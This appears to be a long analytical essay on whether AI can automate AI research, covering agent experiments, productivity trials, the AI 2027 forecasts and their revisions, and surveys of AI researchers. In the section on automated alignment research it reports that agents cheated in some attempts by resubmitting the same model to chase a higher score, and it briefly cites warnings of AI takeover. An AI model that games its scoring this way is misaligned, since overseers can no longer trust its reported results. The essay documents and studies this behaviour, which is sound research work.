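One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns, before anyone knows the right answers, that a model making predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, rented chips and full web access.

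The agents did all the engineering for the research. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the finished papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected most to its main conclusion that no signal from inside the model would work. The agent had drawn this conclusion after trying a few signals that failed, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the agent had hand-picked its traits. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

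The agents' logs show that much of what went wrong happened early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. An AI reviewer that they could consult accepted none of their drafts in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

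Two rejections are very weak evidence about how often agents fail. If agents wrote an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would still fail in a quarter of such tests. NeurIPS also rejects most of the papers that people submit. The reviewers knew that an AI had written these papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

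The way the agents failed is better evidence than the number of failures. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw most of the same weaknesses, so a fault in one agent program can't explain them. This agent did spend its whole $3,000, but it did so in just over two days and spent most of the money trying out hypotheses. The models are no longer the newest, but METR's November tests had similar results, with models failing to design a single useful evaluation.

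Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did.

### When a program keeps the score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

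Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, since the task stayed the same. The human comparison is fairly limited, because it doesn't show what a person could achieve in a week.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a task closer to research. They chose ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving people, agreeing with a user's false beliefs or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the fault out of a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from several benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to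 48 hours.

The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for reducing one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea for each of these seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the agents' methods really worked, but the size of their lead over the human ideas is much less certain.

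In another experiment, which came closer to AI improving its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

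### Why the score matters so much

An automatic score lets an agent succeed without good judgement. If only 2% of an agent's ideas are good, and a program reliably picks out the best, an agent that tries 150 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one good one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). A person who can try only one idea has to choose well at the start. Agents also try ideas quickly and cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

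Without a reliable score, most of the extra ideas that pass review may be bad. If three of 150 ideas were good, a reviewer who recognised all three but also approved 5% of the bad ones would pass about ten ideas, about seven of them bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse case in alignment research, where people and agents overlook the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong answer.

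Chen and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a promising idea hardly matters when a program can test so many. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The agents also didn't need much originality, since 98% of their methods for reducing flattery of the user's beliefs followed one approach from the existing literature.

But people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. That choice mattered because when agents optimised for only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

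An earlier Anthropic project divided the work in the same way. People chose the problem and decided how to score it. The problem was how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

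If AI could judge research reliably, developers could turn open-ended questions into scored tasks and train models on them. Encouragingly, the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS test raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which had access to the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%, but these human choices were easy to beat because they were mistakes. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

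Anthropic argues that this weakness needn't limit AI much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while great new ideas come years apart. If that's right, scored tasks resemble most of the work that improves AI, and the NeurIPS questions matter less than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. None of the tests can settle this disagreement, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than any other disagreement about them.

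### Trials with software developers

Before agents could attempt whole projects, METR measured how much AI helped people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

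People still cite this result against claims of large speed-ups, but the tools date from early 2025 and were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The finding that people misjudged how much the tools helped them is less dated, and it is a good reason to distrust staff polls like Anthropic's.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have slightly slowed either group.

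These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably bring a material speed-up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or not at all.

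### Twice the output and the same number of careful reviews

Observational studies can follow people who would refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output. The average number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

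AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, which removes changes that affected everyone, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain from AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these understate an effect that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the 1.46-fold estimate could be too high.

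Code review did not keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

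Output per developer doubled, but each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, accounting for most of the extra load. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of its code.

Something similar may be happening in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and finds that people review about 80% of pull requests that show no sign of AI use, but below 30% of those from contributors with the strongest signs of automation. The rate for those contributors was already about 50% in early 2024, before such automation was in use, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

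At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Research has no equally quick check. Faulty code often crashes, but a mistaken conclusion about which training method works best could mislead a company for months. The company can have people keep checking results carefully, in which case their time limits how much AI can speed up research, or it can trust AI to do the checking.

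### What would show that people are unnecessary

These tests cover writing code, running experiments, improving a known score and, in two cases, answering a question someone else had chosen. None requires AI to decide which problems a laboratory should work on, divide chips between competing projects, or follow a line of research for months and build on its own results. They also use small models or modest budgets, so they can't show whether AI would make good decisions about a frontier training run.

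Success on the NeurIPS questions would be a big step, but people would still have chosen the questions. Even a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to beat people working without AI. To show that people had become unnecessary, AI alone would have to do as well as people and AI together.

A company could test whether AI can do AI research on its own by randomly assigning research programmes either to AI alone or to teams of people and AI, with equal compute. Ho and Whitfill proposed a similar experiment for studying compute limits. The AI would choose its own problems, and independent researchers would then check the findings and measure how much they improved later models. If 30% of projects succeeded in each group, the company would need about 260 projects per group to show with reasonable confidence that AI alone was no more than ten percentage points worse.

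To look for an early sign using fewer resources, a company could have researchers mark each AI decision they would overrule, then follow the researchers' choice in half of those cases and the AI's in the other half. If the human choices stopped producing better results, the researchers' judgement would no longer be improving those decisions.

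## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

No company has run a test like that on a whole research programme, so any date for full automation is still an estimate. The best-known estimate is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario based on a forecast. In the story, a company called OpenBrain has an AI that takes over its coding in March 2027, takes over its research in August and becomes superintelligent in December.

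They did not consider every detail of the story likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the fictional AI develops, because any specific guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. The dates are better supported, because they come from two numerical forecasts that accompanied the story, one for the arrival of automated coding and one for what follows.

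### From automated coding to superintelligence

The coding milestone was the superhuman coder (SC), which is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many SC agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. To estimate when the SC would arrive, the forecasters mainly extended the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon seemed long enough for an SC. They allowed for the horizon to double faster over time and for AI to speed up research along the way.

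Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, then assumed that the SC arrives in March 2027 and estimated how long it would take to reach each later milestone. For each gap between milestones, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI's help or more training compute. They also guessed how much AI would speed up the research at the start and end of the gap, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up rises from the first value to the second.

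| Gap | Human-only time | Research speed-up | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| SAR to Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

These are medians. At a constant speed-up of 5, four years of human work would take almost ten months, and at 25 it would take two. If the speed-up rises from a to b by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, H years of human work take:

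H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the gap between SC and SAR, the formula gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or just under five months. The simulation's median is a little lower because of the 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR. For the other two gaps, the formula gives almost exactly the times in the table. Under this formula, halving all the speed-ups would double all the times.

The speed-ups are therefore crucial, but there was little evidence for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an SC would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time and people would still decide which ones to run. They got the 5 by multiplying guesses, such as a factor of 1.5 to 3 for concentrating a company's chips on one project at a time. The same method gave 417 for a SAR, but they rejected that as too high and chose 25,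 relying on surveys that included a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers and the answers of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The human-only times are just as uncertain. To estimate the 19 years between SAR and SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to reach a SAR. Those five years raise the total research from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap in ability between SAR and SIAR is by definition twice as large, so the total must be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, which brings it to about 34 years. If reaching a SAR took ten more years instead of five, the total would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80, and people would need 60 years to get from SAR to SIAR. By the formula above, AI would then need 11 months instead of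 four.

The forecast gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Quoting only the median makes the forecast seem far more certain than it was.

### The most likely year and the median

Many people thought 2027 was the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

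Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when he began writing the scenario and 2028 by the time it came out. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model's date for the SC was December 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the coding forecast. He mainly criticized a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters had given this curve a probability of around 45%. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then.

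On such a curve, the predicted date hardly depends on how capable AI is today. If AI needs 20 more doublings to become an SC, they would take about 39 months. If it were a thousand times worse and needed 30 doublings, they would take about 43 months. With steady exponential growth, the extra ten doublings would add almost four years. Titotal also showed that the curve, when extended backwards, fitted METR's past measurements badly, and he objected that the forecasters had no good reason for choosing that shape.

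The forecasters had answered titotal's questions before he published, and they accepted some of his corrections. But they defended the accelerating curve on conceptual grounds, since a model that can work for a year may need few new skills to work for two. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish how much, so the 10% remains a guess. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast, stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

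I think titotal was right that the model showed what followed from its authors' beliefs, and gave someone who started with different beliefs little reason to change them.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model in December 2025. The model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It then projects how AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how the resulting speed-up feeds back into progress. Research taste matters a lot in this model because, with a fixed number of chips, a company can gain more from choosing better experiments than from coding faster. Kokotajlo assumes taste improves about 30% faster than Lifland assumes, so he forecasts a faster takeoff.

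The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did, in significant part because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before then. News reports treated this as a retreat. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 gives the new dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips.

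The forecast still depended heavily on one guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter for how quickly the time horizon's growth accelerates could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This is the same weakness titotal had found in the older model. METR's researcher suspected that nobody could estimate this parameter from time horizons, and suggested using direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work.

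The medians then moved earlier three times in a year:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks because a SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder. Before that change, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

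The main reason for the April revision was METR's data. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months, and they cut this to between four and four and a half months. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated, while noting that many other researchers disagreed.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. The gain would then have to grow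 from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, putting the arrival in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date would be November 2027.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. He also based his doubling time partly on the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, which makes Lifland's agreement with him less informative.

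### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in compute and staff slowed.

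An average like this can hide a failure on the most important measure, AI's speed-up of software research. Progress on benchmarks and revenue was fairly close to the scenario, but the forecasters estimated in February that the speed-up was only about 17% of what they had predicted. Part of that shortfall arose because they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. The scenario also has China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that.

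### November 2026: from METR's report to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. The METR report was the biggest single reason for these forecasts.

They calculated that METR's findings, that progress was twice as fast and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, while taking 80% of the increase gives 1.8. This difference is much smaller than the one created by the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If progress were 1.3 times as fast, the logarithmic method would give a 1.2-fold acceleration from AI, and if it were three times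 as fast, 2.4-fold.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. His August figures for coding help to explain the low probability. He put the uplift at 2, with the gain above 1 doubling every five months, which implies an uplift of about 2.5 by November. On Cotra's assumptions about compute and experiments, 2.5 times as much research labour would speed up overall progress only about 1.3-fold, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would require nearly six times as much labour. Either AI was helping far more than Kokotajlo had believed, extra labour sped up progress more than he had assumed, or METR's figure is too high.

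Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They based their new dates on several simpler extrapolations and on the old model.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate; also leaves out further speed-up |
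| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | Also leaves out further speed-up |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that a software explosion happens |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | Relies on runs the model considered very unlikely |

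The dates are only about a year and a half apart, whereas the 80% interval Lifland gave in August for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The closeness of the dates is misleading because most of the methods extrapolate from recent Anthropic data. If those data exaggerate how much AI is helping, most of the dates are too early. Omitting the speed-up from further automation has the opposite effect, making the dates too late.

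I find February 2027 the least convincing date. To get it, the forecasters ran their model many times with different parameters and kept the runs that matched METR's result. In the typical run they kept, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. In an early result from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. But the agents in the NeurIPS experiment showed poor judgement on open questions, and so did the models in METR's November tests. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later.

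They also calculate that a 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of the original scenario. In February they had found AI's contribution to research far behind the scenario. AI may have started to help much more over those nine months, but the basis for the comparison also changed, because the earlier grade used the forecasters' own estimates of uplift and the later one used METR's estimate for a single company.

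### Who else moved

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave some of the earliest dates. thezvi reports that he considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, or between about May and November 2027. In Mother Jones, he gives a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. These are warnings about a risk and only weak evidence of his median for a SAR.

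In 2022, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2040, but she now expects much faster progress. The date she gives for extreme superintelligence, within a year, comes from what she calls a naive reading of some of the evidence, so it isn't her median either.

In mid-2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his median for AI that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought the difficulty of learning on the job would hold AI back. Zvi Mowshowitz lists him among those who revised their views after METR's report. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly, and still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds because of the report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration.

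Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had reached an early date without METR's report. His *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He relied mainly on public benchmarks. On one, in which AI must reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a harder test, in which AI fine-tunes small language models, the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by human researchers.

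Clark doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet. But like Anthropic, he argues that it may not need to, because most progress comes from what he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. His date therefore depends much less on research taste than the AI Futures Project's dates do.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that human-level AI was about a decade away, around 2035. That December, according to Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C*, new coding agents impressed him so much that he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. He had changed his mind about coding, but he could still expect human-level AI around 2035. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from real work at OpenAI and Google contradict the original scenario, and he counts its authors' recent updates among the forecasts that predict a singularity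 too soon.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment. This date is a target, and a company may set a target early to motivate its staff or impress investors. OpenAI will also decide whether it has met the target, as it did with its "research intern".

### How many independent forecasts?

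The AI Futures Project, Christiano and Cotra moved to similar dates within two weeks, but they were all responding to the same report. Their agreement shows that they read METR's findings in a similar way and adds no evidence that the findings are accurate.

They also could not check the most important step. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. That makes AI the most plausible remaining cause, but it doesn't establish the 80% figure, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

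The forecasters also know one another. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra works at METR, though not on this report. People who talk regularly can adopt each other's mistakes as well as correct them.

The forecast dates would change a lot if the true AI contribution were 1.2, the bottom of METR's range. Greenblatt had expected roughly that figure for 2026, and it would remove most of Lifland's reason for moving his forecast from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo would revise his date less, because he already expected an Automated Coder in November 2027 before he saw the report.

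Clark's forecast is more independent, since he made it six months earlier from public data. It supports automated research by the end of 2028 but gives little support to 2027. OpenAI's figures of 18 November show a much smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues had published eight days earlier, so they could not take these figures into account. The figures are a reason to doubt that the whole industry is speeding up as fast as Anthropic appears to be, but a SAR in 2027 would require only one company to develop it.

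## Surveys and forecasting panels

Few forecasters moved their predictions to 2027, and most of those who did were reacting to one report. Surveys reach thousands of people outside that group. The best known are by AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do everything people can.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can contact who has recently published in leading AI venues. These were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and since 2023 they have also included three more conferences and a journal.

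| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and repeats the 2016 dates. AI Impacts did not publish the results of its December 2024 survey until September 2026. The table takes those figures from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The article reports that the analysis kept only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies because AI Impacts had invited some people by mistake.

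The 50% date in these surveys is the year in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the typical respondent's own median. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers before averaging. If three people give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of arriving by 2047, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. The type of curve they use also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

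The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the next fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the rest, so the addition of new venues doesn't explain the jump. Across 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program, the 50% date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. It is odd that the forecast for all tasks moved so much more than the forecasts for individual ones. The general mood about AI may have affected the long-range dates more than any detailed view of how it would progress.

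Researchers predicted that HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and about 18 years away in the latest one, so the predicted wait has shortened over time. Forecasters who use all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. If anything, their dates should move slightly later each year that passes without HLMI or other relevant news. Two revisions toward earlier dates since 2022 suggest that events surprised the researchers twice, or that they were slow to adjust to the first surprise. If they were slow, the latest survey's date of 2042 is probably still too late.

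Some forecasts have moved later. The forecast date for full automation of labour was 28 years later in 2022 than in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a separate survey from late 2019, in which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The survey also repeated the question to some people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

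### Every task and every occupation

In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The forecast date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for HLMI, although it should be no later, since occupations consist of tasks.

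Slow adoption can't explain the gap, and neither can work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The instructions for both questions were to ignore such work and to think about what was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than people who have been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

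thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects that respondents didn't think very hard. Taken together, the two dates describe a world in which machines do everything better than people for two generations, including AI research, while some occupations remain beyond them. Nobody had to believe this, since the two dates are averages over different sets of answers. But if researchers had a settled view of when machines would match people, the wording should not have shifted it by most of a century.

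Some accounts make the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation look more reasonable than it is by misstating AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That would be a much easier milestone than full automation, so an earlier date would make sense.

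Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that pace. If a field had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20. The median result was 19 years, or about 2042. This is closer to the date for tasks than to the date for occupations, but it supports the earlier task date only modestly, because one area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

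### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, respondents who gave years put HLMI in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

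AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the difference in dates almost certainly comes from how the question was asked rather than who answered it. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. One possible reason is that people without a firm view take cues from the numbers in the question. If it mentions 50 years, they may reserve a good part of the probability for the period between 20 and 50 years. If asked for a year instead, the same people might say "about twenty years" without checking what that implies about the next ten.

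Researchers surveyed in the same month gave dates from 2040 to 2116 for roughly the same event, depending on the question. This range is much wider than the change between any two of the surveys, so the dates themselves deserve much less trust than the changes over time. The changes are still informative because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, and even the later of the two HLMI dates in 2023 was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

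### What researchers think of the explosion argument

Survey respondents also rated the argument for an intelligence explosion. They read that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, including progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

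Other questions asked what would follow HLMI.

| Median probability, 2023 | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

Most of these medians are the same as in 2016. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher doesn't expect an intelligence explosion but takes the possibility seriously. The answers are more consistent than they first seem. The argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect within five years, so a person can think it has an even chance of being right and still doubt that much will happen within two years.

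These answers are weaker evidence about an explosion in software alone. The two-year period starts only when machines can do every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. On the modern argument, AI takes over AI research well before that, so much of the acceleration could be over before the period begins. The survey question closest to this argument is about automating the occupation of AI researcher. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for that occupation moved earlier, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later.

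People closer to the research also disagree with one another. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting with coding and mathematics to developing AI by itself, but not on what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. With only 25 people, the interviews are weak evidence of how common each view is.

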